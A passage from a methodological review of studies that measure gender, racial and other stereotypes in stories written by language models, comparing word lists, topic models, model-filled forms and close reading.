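This affected a result about Christians. The researchers had expected fewer harmful pairs about Christians in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian, but found more. In the English stories, 46 percent of the Christian characters were Latin American, 78 percent had low incomes and nearly half were immigrants. So when 12 models gave Christian characters a basic education unusually often, the stereotype may have been about working-class Latin Americans. A table of two attributes can't show whether the stereotype was about them or about Christians. Comparing Christian and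 non-Christian characters from the same region and with the same income would help, and the published dataset contains the data needed to do this.

### Open questions about bedtime stories

A form can also include open-ended questions, which allow answers nobody anticipated. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,531 English bedtime stories from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mixtral, using prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." Some prompts added the parent's nationality, ethnicity or religion. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the same for the rest. This produced 2,536 different attributes, which the researchers sorted into physical, emotional, mental, moral and other.

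To check GPT-4o's lists, they turned each list into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were. The two people's lists had an average similarity of 84.52 out of 100, and GPT-4o's lists had a similarity of 75.49 to the human ones. These numbers are hard to judge without a baseline. Most heroes of bedtime stories are brave and kind, so lists from two unrelated stories might also be similar. And since opposites often have similar embeddings, a list that called a timid child brave might score only slightly lower.

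In the study's best-known result, attributes related to appearance rose by 55.26 percent for girls compared with boys. The paper gives this figure in the abstract and the conclusion but doesn't show the counts behind it. If 10 of every 100 attributes for boys concerned looks, the figure for girls would be 15 or 16, but the actual share for boys could be higher or lower. The abstract describes the girls as protagonists, while the conclusion refers to stories written for girls. The conclusion's description fits the prompts better, because they gave the gender of the child who would hear the story.

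The prompt asking GPT-4o for general attributes included an instruction to use only those in the text, but the separate prompt for physical characteristics did not. If the 55.26 percent relies on answers to the second prompt, GPT-4o may also have added some of the descriptions of hair and eyes itself, and may have done so more often for girls.

Other results point in the same direction but are weaker. The attribute word most closely tied to stories for daughters was *hair*, followed by *black* and *gentle*, while the words tied to stories for sons included *young*, *adventurous* and *hero*. The correlation for *hair* was only 0.11, so knowing that a story was for a daughter barely helps predict whether it mentions her hair. The choice of model mattered more. Physical traits made up 19.1 percent of the attributes in Llama 3's stories and 6.5 percent in Mixtral's.

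### Heritage, deserts and villages

Rooein and colleagues also say in their abstract that stories about non-Western children emphasise heritage, tradition and family far more than stories about Western children. Their printed results are better evidence that models treat minority identities as a matter of ancestry. *Heritage* had a correlation of 0.38 with African-American parents and 0.48 with Jewish ones, and *family* and *oriented* were among the top words for Latino parents. Many of these families live in the West. When the prompt gave a nationality, none of the three themes was among the top attribute words for African, Asian, Middle Eastern or South American parents.

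The settings show a clearer contrast between regions. Stories for Middle Eastern parents were set in a desert 76 percent of the time, and stories for White parents were set somewhere magical 74 percent of the time. All but one of the 135 stories for Tajik parents were set in the mountains. Tajikistan is mountainous, so no single story is wrong, but a child who heard all of them would never hear about a Tajik city. Village settings reveal little about how models portray non-Western countries, because they were almost as common in stories for German parents (78 percent) as in stories for Nigerian parents (82 percent).

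The open question also revealed a stereotype that StereoTales could not record. In the stories of two of the three models, *strong* and *resilient* were among the words most strongly associated with African-American parents. This matches what Cheng and colleagues found by comparing word frequencies.

### The same family in eight languages

Another team extended the idea to eight languages in *BIASEDTALES-ML*, with 349,920 stories from three small open models. Every prompt states the parent's nationality, religion, social class and role, and whether the story is for a girl, a boy or a child. The researchers used every combination in every language, so the prompt for a working-class Muslim mother from Egypt appears in Japanese as well as Arabic. This separates the effect of the language from that of the family's country. Most StereoTales prompts don't specify a country, so language and country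 change together in that collection.

A larger model, Qwen-3-14B, extracted adjectives for the protagonist, words for the setting, and cultural references. The researchers compared how common each kind of adjective was in stories for boys and for girls. The two larger story-writing models used more communal adjectives for girls in all eight languages. For boys, Qwen-3-8B favoured words about intellect, especially in Arabic and Russian, while Llama-3.1-8B favoured words about agency, especially in Japanese and Spanish. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, showed hardly any difference by gender in these categories, which the researchers attributed to its generic stories and limited vocabulary.

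Qwen's overall pattern was similar in most languages. Llama-3.1-8B's pattern in English had little in common with its pattern in several other languages, and was sometimes the reverse. An English test would therefore predict Qwen's pattern in other languages reasonably well, but Llama's poorly.

Llama-3.1-8B also described boys and girls more differently in Spanish, Russian and Arabic, which have grammatical gender, than in languages without it. This difference probably comes from the model. If the extraction software had created it by counting *curioso* and *curiosa*, the masculine and feminine forms of "curious" in Spanish, as two different traits, Qwen's stories would likely show it too, but they went through the same extraction and showed no such gap.

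The results for Swahili are the least reliable. According to *BIASEDTALES-ML*, only 49 percent of the stories requested in Swahili passed an automatic language check, compared with at least 95 percent for every other language. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Swahili pass rate was 31 percent.

Two graduate researchers checked the extraction on 100 stories in each language, using translation tools for languages they didn't know. They judged that the text fully or partly supported 85.6 percent of the extracted attributes. This check was far larger than the one for StereoTales, but the checkers did not list the attributes Qwen-3-14B had missed, so the method's coverage is unknown. The researchers warn that coverage may be worse for expressions specific to one culture.

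### What a row of attributes leaves out

Le Jeune and colleagues describe their method as discovery because it can find pairs of attributes that nobody named in advance. A researcher writing a list might not have thought to check whether models make farmers illiterate, which five of them did. But the method can find only the 5,774 ordered pairs of different attributes that the form's 79 values allow. The choice of fields therefore limits what it can find, just as the choice of words limits a word list. For example, no field covers whether a character is brave, beautiful, obedient or resilient.

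The form also has only one row per story, for the main character, so it can't record that a White manager rescues an immigrant employee, or who gives orders to whom. *Biased Tales* also covers only the main character, and *BIASEDTALES-ML* acknowledges that its lists of adjectives and settings leave out interactions, causes and sequences of actions.

StereoTales records characters as they are at the beginning of a story, which leaves out much of the plot. For example, two stories might each follow a Mexican woman who cleans offices for low pay. In one, she organises her coworkers and wins them a raise. In the other, a kind executive notices her and pays for her daughter's education. Both women could have identical rows in the data, which then couldn't distinguish a model that always wrote the first story from one that always wrote the second.

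The form would miss the main point of the Li Hua story that Cheng and colleagues printed in the same way. It could record that she is a woman from Eastern Asia and, because it describes the beginning of the story, might list her as a student. It has no field for the years she spends proving to her colleagues that she belongs.

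## Fifteen stories read closely by literary scholars

The StereoTales form could not record who rescues whom in a story, but anyone who reads the story can see it. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, read 15 stories in full, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Close reading means interpreting a small number of texts with attention to description, action, relationships and plot. The researchers looked for what they call narrative bias, a stereotype that emerges from several descriptions and actions together. These 15 stories were their whole collection, unlike the stories about Li Hua, Jack and Delilah Washington, which Cheng and colleagues picked from a large collection as illustrations.

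### A prompt built like a fairy tale

The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp sorted the characters of fairy tales into seven types, including the hero, the villain and the princess. In his scheme the hero is a man and the princess is the woman he wants. Raffini and colleagues reduced the seven types to five by merging the helper with the donor, who gives the hero something useful, and dropping the false hero to keep the stories simple. They renamed the hero "main character" and the princess "desired character", but kept the names of the villain and the dispatcher, who sends the hero on the quest.

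The plot structure came from Gustav Freytag, a nineteenth-century German writer who described drama as a pyramid. The prompt specified a story of about 500 words in five phases (Exposition, Rise, Climax, Return or Fall, and Catastrophe), with a physical and psychological description of every character. It left the setting, the tone and the characters' genders to the models.

The researchers filled in a reading form for each story, noting how well it followed the prompt, what its characters were like and which gender biases they saw in it. They then analysed the gender of each role, the descriptions, the actions and finally the plots. In the workshop slides *Stereotipi di genere impliciti nelle narrazioni degli LLM*, Raffini (2025) gives "who saves whom" as an example of what computational methods could miss.

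The models did not follow the prompt consistently. Two stories had no dispatcher, and Gemini named its main character Elara every time. Claude wrote crime plots with a heroine, a villain and a group of helpers, so the researchers had to decide which character best fitted each of the other roles.

### The gender of each role

| Role | Propp's version | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main character | Hero | 27% | 73% |
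| Villain | Villain | 100% | 0% |
| Helper | Helper and donor | 67% | 33% |
| Desired character | Princess | 47% | 47% |
| Dispatcher | Dispatcher | 62% | 38% |

(The remaining 6 percent of desired characters is one story in which the thing desired was an object.)

All 15 villains were men. If male and female villains were equally likely, this would happen in about one in 33,000 such samples, so the tendency is clear even if stories by the same model are often similar. The models may still sometimes write female villains. If one villain in ten were a woman, a sample of 15 would contain none about a fifth of the time.

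The figure of 73 percent for female main characters (11 of 15 stories) is less informative, because no single model had a rate close to it. Gemini and Claude chose a woman in all ten of their stories, and ChatGPT did so in one of its five. A study of ChatGPT alone would have reported 20 percent.

All four heroes came from ChatGPT, and ten of the eleven heroines came from Gemini and Claude. This weakens every later comparison between heroes and heroines, because any difference between them could be a difference between the models.

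### Beauty and endurance

The women in the stories were often graceful, pale, slim or red-haired, and some were small or injured. Their strength was mostly inner, in the form of resilience, empathy and wisdom. The men were robust, imposing or scarred, and those who weren't strong tended to be old, lame or odd-looking. Gemini emphasized women's beauty less than the other two models did and made some of its women physically strong.

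The stories mention looks because the prompt required a physical description of every character, but that doesn't explain why the women were beautiful and the men rugged. Part of the contrast comes from the villains. Roughly a third of the male characters were villains, and the models gave them scars, mechanical parts and sharp faces. A female villain might have looked much the same. Comparing the women only with male heroes and helpers would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't report how many characters had each trait.

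Raffini and colleagues compare the beautiful, resilient heroine to those of recent Disney films, who follow their principles instead of looking for love. They still call her a stereotype, because the models produced so few other kinds of heroine. They found the men even more old-fashioned, because most were rescuers or villains.

The heroines were active. They climbed ridges, escaped threats, confronted villains and made decisions that moved the plot. The heroes crossed obstacles, repaired things, fought and saved people. The researchers contrast female endurance with male force, but both groups confronted the villain, and four heroes, all written by one model, are too few to support much of a contrast.

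The desired characters make a fairer comparison, since seven were women and seven were men. The women were mostly companions, captives or sources of inspiration, while the men more often protected or guided someone, though some were passive too. A role modelled on a princess encourages passivity, but this applied equally to the women and the men.

### A strong heroine who is saved

In one of Gemini's stories, the heroine flees from the villain and the male desired character saves her. Raffini and colleagues summarise the plot but don't print the story, so here is an invented version with the same outline:

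> Brave Elara led the villagers over the ridge and commanded them to hide. She was strong, but Corvin caught her at the cliff and tied her up. Kael cut the rope and carried her to safety.

A power list that includes *strong*, *brave*, *command* and *lead* gives Elara four power words and Kael none, because *cut* and *carried* aren't on it. By this measure Elara is easily the most powerful person in the story, even though she is tied up during the climax. If the last sentence were "Elara cut the rope and carried Kael to safety," her score would still be four and his would still be zero.

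Adding *rescue* to the list would help only a little. If the last sentence said that Kael rescued her, he would have one power word, compared with her four. The program counts every match equally, even though a reader gives more weight to the scene that settles the conflict.

Other stories contain weaker forms of the pattern. In one by Gemini, an aspiring artist finds her courage through a successful male artist. In another, a mysterious messenger interrupts the final confrontation. In Claude's stories, a man typically steps in to protect the heroine when a fight turns physical. Two of ChatGPT's four heroes rescue a woman, but in one of these stories the freed woman tells the hero, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage." Someone who only counted rescues would record her as another helpless woman and miss her objection.

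How often a man saved the heroine is less clear. According to Raffini's slides, male desired characters "often" saved Gemini's heroines, but the paper describes only one clear case in five stories. In another of the five, the heroine is a ship's captain who tries to save a man and fails, and the villain kills everyone. The researchers suggest that her failure shows how hard the old pattern is to overturn. If a saved heroine and a heroine who tries to save a man both count as evidence for the pattern, it is unclear what would count against it. The prompt may also have led to the deaths, since it required a "Catastrophe". In Freytag's scheme this is the phase that decides the hero's fate, but a model could take the word literally.

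The prompt also required a helper, so the models chose only who helped the heroine. All the heroes' helpers were men, while 55 percent of the heroines' helpers were women. The paper doesn't report how often the heroes needed saving. If men saved heroes as often as heroines, the plots would be better evidence that the models cast men as rescuers than that they portray women as helpless.

Stories from prompts that didn't ask for a helper offer some support. *The African Woman is Rhythmic and Soulful* (2024) reports that GPT-4's stories about girls and women often included a mentor and typically had more supporting characters.

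### Whether depth makes up for numbers

Raffini and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not be representative and that the assigned roles may have influenced the portrayals. They argue that close reading can find relevant features even in a few texts, and that a fixed prompt makes the stories comparable.

The reply is convincing for claims about what a model can write. One story is enough to show that a capable heroine may still need a man to save her, which a count of female leads would miss. But 15 stories are too few to show how common such plots are, however carefully someone reads them. If a man saved the main character in 40 percent of stories about heroines and 20 percent of stories about heroes, it would take roughly 80 stories of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 500 words each, those 160 stories would be about as long as a novel, so people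 could still read them all.

Software can also help choose what to read. *Clustering discourses* generated 2,100 stories in Portuguese about Black and white women and used software to group similar ones. The researchers then read a selection and identified three recurring themes: overcoming social hardship, mythical ancestry and self-realisation.

A fixed prompt makes stories easier to compare, but it doesn't show that another reader would interpret them the same way. Muthukumarana and colleagues measured how far their three readers agreed, while Raffini and colleagues report no such figure. Their paper is also inconsistent about which story has an object in place of a desired character. A table lists a Gemini story, the discussion of the roles gives a ChatGPT story, and the plot summaries describe two ChatGPT stories with an object. With only 15 stories, reclassifying one desired character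 changes the percentages for that role by almost 7 points. A second reader working separately with the same form would probably have caught the error.

### Sentences read for power

Scholars have read generated text closely in other ways, with different results. *At the intersection of humanity and technology* (Palacios Barea, Boeren and Ferreira Goncalves, 2023) uses critical discourse analysis, which examines how wording makes unequal power seem natural. For example, analysts look for groups that a text defines by contrast with each other and for what the text leaves out.

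The researchers had GPT-3 complete 56 short prompts about looks, strength, jobs, chores, intellect and feelings. Each prompt named a group defined by race, gender or both. One began, "Some people are more intelligent than others", and gave white people as the example. The completions were short statements rather than stories, so they had no plots to analyse.

GPT-3 generated the claim that white people were more intelligent than Black people, followed by a false explanation about their cognitive development. It also generated the claim that white women were more intelligent than Black women, but followed this with a statement that no scientific evidence supported it. Palacios Barea and colleagues found that only prompts about white people, white men and men led to claims of superior ability backed by reasons. A program that counted the word *intelligent* would not have distinguished claims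 followed by reasons from those that were then withdrawn.

Interpretation can also be selective. When the prompts concerned jobs, GPT-3 described women as housewives with mostly low-skilled work and men as breadwinners with mostly skilled work. The researchers discuss this contrast at length, but not a sentence that appears in both answers, which describes the group in question as heads of households who manage the finances. That sentence fits badly with a neat division into housewives and breadwinners.

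The researchers acknowledge that their prompts invited comparisons between groups. They ran each prompt only once to keep the material consistent, which hides how much GPT-3's answers vary. A second run could have produced a different claim.

### Love stories about artificial humans

Beguš (2023), in *Experimental narratives*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer models. Her two prompts were based on the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor who falls in love with his statue, and didn't specify any character's gender. One asked for a story about a human who creates an artificial human and falls in love with it. The other asked for a story in which a second person falls in love with the creation.

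In 2019, 250 American crowdworkers wrote one story each. In March 2023, Beguš collected 40 stories from GPT-3.5 and 40 from GPT-4. Beguš then compared all 330 stories using statistics and an analysis of characters, themes and plots.

| | Human writers | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional gender roles | 68.8% | 35% |
| Female creator | 10% | about 25% |
| Male artificial human | 26.8% | 22.5% |
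| Same-sex relationship | 7.3% | 12.5% |

Beguš concludes that the AI stories, especially GPT-4's, were more progressive about gender roles and sexuality. Most of the table supports this, but male artificial humans were slightly less common in the AI stories. GPT-3.5 also left the gender of many characters unspecified, as the prompt did, which lowers the share of traditional stories without any characters reversing gender roles.

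The overall difference in same-sex relationships between the human and AI stories is small enough to be due to chance. But all ten AI examples came from GPT-4 and make up a quarter of its stories, clearly more than the human share. Some of those stories were not independent. Beguš generated half of them in a shared window, and in one case a polyamorous relationship from one story continued in the next.

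GPT-4's stories were progressive mainly in casting women as 21 of the 40 creators. Across both models, the descriptions of the artificial humans remained stereotyped. Intelligence came up 21 times each for female and male creations, but beauty came up 19 times for the female ones and 3 times for the male ones. Raffini and colleagues later found a similar combination of capable women and an emphasis on their looks.

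Race was absent from all 80 AI stories. When Beguš asked GPT-4 about race afterwards, it made one character half Irish and half African. It connected the Irish half with an artistic, passionate spirit and the African half with resilience, which Cheng and colleagues had found in portrayals of Black women.

Beguš attributes the change in casting to alignment, the training developers use to make a model's behaviour fit chosen values. She told Pohl, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that developers' choices can override values in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but she, like Spillner, could not check it.

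### Why readers disagree

In a more recent study, *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) reached bleaker conclusions than either Beguš or Raffini and colleagues. They collected 96 stories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, using 12 names that suggested different South African communities. They concluded that the models characterized women by their feelings and men by their plans, and that Black characters faced hardship while white characters moved freely through institutions.

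Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. A quest with a villain forces the main character to act, so Raffini and colleagues unsurprisingly found active heroines. McKenna and Tshuma used two quieter openings, and a heroine can spend the whole of either story thinking. In one, a character gets out of bed. In the other, a character collects a school-leaving certificate and looks forward to telling the family.

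Differences between prompts can also distort comparisons within a single study. McKenna and Tshuma contrast Mthokozisi, a Black man who straightens his sheets and whispers some encouragement to himself, with Schalk, a white man who plans to thank his teachers and register for university. These details suggest that Mthokozisi's scene came from the prompt about getting out of bed and Schalk's from the one about the certificate, which naturally leads to plans. The researchers also illustrate the gender difference by comparing Schalk with Nompilo, a Black woman, so race and gender change together. They call their findings suggestive, and the examples would be stronger if each pair of characters came from the same prompt and differed only in race or only in gender.

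Researchers also judge the stories by different standards. Beguš compared AI stories with those of human amateurs, while Raffini and colleagues measured the AI stories they studied against an ideal of equal treatment. A collection can be more progressive than what crowdworkers wrote in 2019 and still fall well short of equality. It can also put more women in male-dominated jobs, as Spillner's stories do, without changing plot elements such as who rescues whom.

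Finally, readers bring different knowledge and expectations. McKenna and Tshuma, who describe themselves as one white and one Black academic in South Africa, noticed how often Black characters lived in townships, the areas to which apartheid confined them. A foreign reader might have taken this for local colour. McKenna and Tshuma also see Mthokozisi as weighed down by all he must overcome, but another reader could reasonably decide that he has a plan, since he keeps a notebook with a business idea and lists of goals.

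### Coding who solves the problem

Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (November 2026) turned part of this kind of reading into a procedure that software can repeat. For their study of ageing, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, they collected 594 stories from Gemini, GPT-5 and Llama. The prompts covered 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking and making friends, and asked for a story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person.

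The researchers then gave each story separately to Claude Opus 5.5, without saying which model had written it or what age the prompt had specified. They asked Claude to identify the protagonist and decide who resolved the central problem: the protagonist, mainly another person or institution, or both equally. They also asked it to record whether anyone who gave substantial help was younger than the protagonist, older, or about the same age.

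| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist resolves the problem | 57% | 46% |
| Someone from another generation helps | 30% | 55% |

The difference in who resolves the problem was not statistically significant. It would have been narrowly significant if every story had counted as separate evidence, but each model answered each prompt three times, often with similar stories, so the researchers grouped those stories in the analysis. Gemini, for example, named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur. The five Elaras in Raffini and colleagues' stories raise the same concern about repetition. Nearly all of the gap came from Llama, whose younger protagonists solved the problem in 64 percent of stories and older ones in 33 percent. Gemini and GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

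The gap in help was significant and was in the same direction in all three models. The wording may have contributed to some of the results, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one written for an older reader.

The researchers also read about 140 of the stories and found that help sometimes turned into control. In one story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's house for his safety. In another, a smart refrigerator locks a drawer to protect its owner. The code for who resolves the problem can miss such scenes, because an older man may solve the main problem after his family has overruled him on something else. But the main examples of control all come from stories about automated systems, a subject that lends itself to plots about losing control.

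Researchers could adapt this procedure to gender by recording the helper's gender instead of relative age. The procedure would then distinguish the two versions of the invented story about Elara and Kael, which the power list could not do. The existing codes only cover problems that somebody solves. Gemini's ship's captain fails and dies, so her story would need a new code for problems that nobody solves.

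The stories would need a different design from Raffini and colleagues' 15. Every model should write equal numbers of stories about heroes and heroines, without being required to include a helper. For race, the prompt should state each protagonist's identity, since first names are an unreliable guide. Comparing combinations of race and gender would also be useful. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), a study of generated biographies, reviews and reference letters, texts about people in both a gender minority and a racial minority, such as Black women, had notably less agentic language. To find the white saviours described in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, the coder would have to record the race of both the helper and the person helped.

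The biggest doubt is how reliable the coder is, since Sojib and colleagues left a comparison with human coders to future work. Gender may be a particular problem. In *Unveiling gender bias in LLM-generated hero and heroine narratives*, researchers changed only the protagonists' gender in each story and asked models to classify the plots. The models had trouble separating gender from plot. For example, they often classified emotional stories about men as a "Heroine's Journey".

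A model with that habit might judge who solved a problem partly by whether a character seemed masculine or feminine. Swapping the characters' genders and coding the stories again would reveal this, and several people could code a sample for comparison. Raffini and colleagues could start with their own 15 stories, whose plots they have already interpreted.

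## What the methods miss, compared

A program that counts words can't tell "Anna rescued Tom" from "Tom rescued Anna", and neither can a topic model, because both ignore word order. A parser can, because it marks who is the subject of "rescued". But grammar isn't always enough, as this invented story shows:

> Anna ran the lighthouse. She chose the new lamp, hired the boatman and ordered the paint. Every Sunday she wrote down her decisions and left the page on Tom's desk. Every Monday she read his pencil marks and decided again.

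Anna is the subject of every verb in the story, so a grammar-based program would record her as powerful and Tom as doing nothing. A reader can see that Tom has the final say, although no sentence states it. Adding verbs to the list wouldn't help, because the story never uses a verb for anything Tom does. The rescue plots that Raffini and colleagues found present the same problem in longer form. A large language model that read the whole lighthouse story could probably work out who was in charge, but only if a researcher thought to ask.

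### How much depends on the list

Counting words from a list has a weakness that the lighthouse story doesn't show, which is that the result depends on who wrote the list. Antoniak and Mimno traced the lists they had collected from 18 papers on bias back to their sources. Seven papers took words from the texts they were studying, six borrowed them from psychology and other social sciences, and in five the researchers picked words themselves. Others adapted existing dictionaries, paid online workers or took names from government statistics. (Many papers used several sources.)

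Some of the lists were too similar to distinguish the groups they were meant to represent. One pair used surnames to represent Black and White Americans, but *Harris* and *Robinson* were on both lists. Antoniak and Mimno measured how far apart each pair of lists was in a set of word embeddings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The surname lists scored 0.05, while the lists for career and family scored 0.93.

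They also tested whether different sensible-looking lists would lead to the same conclusion. They trained embeddings on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and of books on history and biography, then used six lists of words for women from earlier research to measure how close those words lay to unpleasant words in each genre. One list began with *woman*, *girl* and *she*, another with *lady*, *nun* and *heroine*, and a third consisted of words such as *baker*, *nanny* and *socialite*. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews, but the results for history and biography varied so much that some lists showed a clear difference between the genres and others showed none.

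This experiment used embeddings, so it doesn't show how much a plain count would vary from list to list. Still, Antoniak and Mimno's advice to compare several lists applies to counts too. The comparison would show whether a result was stable, but all the lists could have the same gap. Any list of insults, for instance, would have missed the praise for resilience in GPT-4's portrayals of Black women.

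A researcher can try to close such gaps with very general traits. *Theory-Grounded Measurement of U.S. Social Stereotypes in English Language Models* (Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2022) uses 16 pairs of opposites, such as *powerless* and *powerful* or *cold* and *warm*, that psychologists had selected to cover most stereotypes of American groups. These work for almost any group, but the researchers acknowledge that the pairs lose detail. *Repellent*, for example, is much vaguer than the stereotype of the angry Black woman. The scales would capture the stereotype of the strong Black woman even less well, since she would probably be rated as powerful and confident, which looks positive.

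### Whether people can make sense of the topics

Topic models don't need a word list, but they are harder to check because there is no correct set of topics. Researchers used to judge a topic model by how well it predicted the words of new texts. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the models that predicted best also produced topics that made sense to people. They took the five most probable words of a topic, added an intruder that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to find it. Most people shown *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow* will pick out *apple*, but when a topic has no clear theme, they can only guess.

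The researchers compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The kind that usually predicted best did worst in the tests with people. All three predicted better with 150 topics than with 50, but for one of them, people found the intruders harder to spot as the number of topics grew. A researcher who set the number of topics by prediction alone could end up with topics that people can't interpret.

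Later researchers mostly switched to automatic "coherence" scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur near one another. The usual one, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares each pair of words with what chance would produce:

NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Suppose *bedroom* and *bath* each occur in 1 percent of short passages and occur together in 0.1 percent. By chance they would occur together in only 0.01 percent, so they do so ten times as often as expected, and their score is 0.33. Two words that always occur together score 1.

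*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 40 papers that introduced topic models based on neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had systematically tested this with people. The researchers then compared LDA, the standard model, with two neural ones, using at least 15 people per topic. One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI, an automatic measure of coherence. People more easily spotted intruders, words added that didn't belong, in that model's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. Even with the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the "significant" differences between models did not appear in people's judgements.

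This is partly because NPMI rewards jargon. Words like *basidia* and *hyphae* hardly ever occur outside articles about fungi, so they score highly together, but few people know them. The intruder test can also underrate a coherent topic. One topic from the *New York Times* included *bedroom*, *bath*, *taxes* and *broker*, and only 23 percent of people found the intruder. The topic makes sense to anyone who knows that the paper prints property listings.

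*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test that is closer to what researchers do with topics. Each person saw a topic's keywords and seven texts that contained the topic to varying degrees, named the category, and then rated how well seven other texts fitted that name. People agreed well on the ratings for LDA topics from Wikipedia (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71), but much less for LDA topics from summaries of bills in the US Congress (0.31). NPMI had essentially no relation to how well the topics did. LDA, by then more than 20 years old, performed at least as well as two newer methods.

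The best language models did these tasks about as well as a randomly chosen person. Which one a researcher uses still matters, because *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (2025) found that different language models judge topics differently.

None of these experiments used stories, but the *ProxAnn* test would suit the "appearance" topic that Lucy and Bamman found in GPT-3's fiction. People would read stories with high and low shares of the topic and rate how much each described someone's looks. If the ratings hardly differed, the topic's share would mostly reflect words like "woman" and "girl".

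### Seven kinds of validity

Kumar and colleagues, who studied texts in the voices of Indian professionals, score each text by its single most gendered sentence. They had software turn every sentence into an embedding, s, and compare it with two averages. One is the average embedding of about 1,000 short sentences built from stereotypically male words, and the other comes from a similar set for female words:

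bias(s) = cos(s, male average) − cos(s, female average)

A positive number means the sentence is closer to the male average. The text's score is the sentence score furthest from zero. If six sentences score +0.02 and one scores −0.03, the whole text scores −0.03 and counts as female-leaning, even though the other six sentences lean male.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) describe seven kinds of validity that social scientists use to judge a measure, and apply them to computer science. As a measure of gender stereotyping, the score does better on some of these than on others.

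The score meets the weakest requirement, face validity, which means that a measure looks plausible. The researchers reasonably expect the most extreme sentence to have the strongest effect on a reader's impression of the character, but they didn't test this.

The score has problems with content validity, which means that a measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. The paper gives *caregiver*, *empathetic* and *supports* as examples of female words, but none of them is on its printed English female list, and *support* is on the male one, along with *weak* and *feeble*. Nearly 20 words are on both lists, including *fight*, *protect*, *help* and *attractive*. These do little harm because they largely cancel out in the subtraction, but they suggest that nobody compared the two lists closely.

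A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. A text's score had the same direction as its average sentence score in 87.2 percent of texts, and as its median sentence score in 77.4 percent. This is an easy test because all three measures use the same sentence scores, yet the score and the median still differed in direction in nearly a quarter of texts. Human judgement would be a harder test, but the researchers didn't compare the scores with their annotators' choices.

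A measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't respond to things it isn't meant to measure. The study's main finding is that describing a character as manipulative or callous makes the text more stereotypically male. But the male list includes *deceive*, *cheat*, *bribe*, *bully* and *threaten*. A text about a scheming nurse would probably be close to those words even if it contained no gender stereotypes. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because prompts about agreeableness and honesty also raised the score, but the study has no way to separate scheming from masculinity.

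Many Hindi verbs change with the gender of the subject. The male list includes the masculine form of "went" and the female list includes the feminine form. A woman who writes "I went" in Hindi may therefore move towards the female average through grammar alone.

A score has predictive validity if it predicts the things outside the measurement that it should. In the study by Lum and colleagues, the trick tests failed this standard because their results didn't correspond to those from three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, exercises for people learning English, and profiles of imaginary customers. The trick tests and the realistic tasks used the same 40 occupations, so different jobs can't explain the mismatch. A model that did well on Kumar and colleagues' score might likewise still write stereotyped bedtime stories.

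For hypothesis validity, the measure should reproduce patterns that researchers already have good reason to expect. The score does this, since texts by male characters scored higher than texts whose prompts stated no gender, and texts by female characters scored lower.

Finally, consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure. If developers trained a model to keep this score near zero, it might learn only to avoid extreme sentences. The lighthouse story has no extreme sentence, so it would probably score near zero.

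### Comparing what each method can detect

The table shows what each method can detect when someone applies it well. "If asked" means the method detects something only if the researcher includes a question about it.

| Method | Unlisted words | Positive stereotypes | Implied traits | Who acts on whom | Plot | Absent groups | How common a pattern is | Needs for another language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
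| Word list, anywhere in the story | No | If listed | No | No | No | No | Yes | New list |
| Word list with a parser | No | If listed | No | Within a sentence | No | No | Yes | New list and parser |
| Topic model | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Comparing words between groups | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Little |
| Inferring traits sentence by sentence | Partly | If listed | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | New model and list |
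| Counting names, genders and roles | No | No | No | If the prompt sets roles | No | Yes | Yes | New name records |
| Language model filling in a form | Yes | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | If asked | Yes | New accuracy check |
| Close reading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Fluent reader |

Counting characters reveals a group's absence only if the prompt doesn't specify which groups the characters belong to. A close reader may also notice that a group is missing, but in 15 stories its absence could easily be due to chance.

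In the column on how common a pattern is, "yes" applies only to the kind of story the researcher collected. Lum and colleagues found little agreement between their realistic tasks, so a pattern may be more or less common under another prompt.

The entries for forms are the least certain. A researcher can ask a language model about anything, but has to think of the question and check the answers. StereoTales, for example, had no field for race, and the model that compared bedtime stories agreed only weakly with human readers.

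### What readers get wrong

Close reading does best in the table, which shows what careful readers can notice, but readers are not always careful. Kumar and colleagues compare two texts by Llama 3.3 in which a domestic worker with a psychopathic personality writes a list of household tasks. The woman plans to sell her employer's cooking oil, shrink some clothes and put extra spice in the dinner to cause a stomachache. The man orders biryani at the household's expense, uses the good china and considers a nap.

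The researchers conclude that the woman is covert and vengeful while the man is openly defiant, in line with stereotypes about aggression. Much of this is convincing, and no word count would have revealed it. But the analysis doesn't mention that the woman is openly defiant too. She plans to do everything on her own terms and warns that anyone who objects will "have to answer to me". With only one text of each kind, the reader also can't tell whether the contrast comes from gender or chance.

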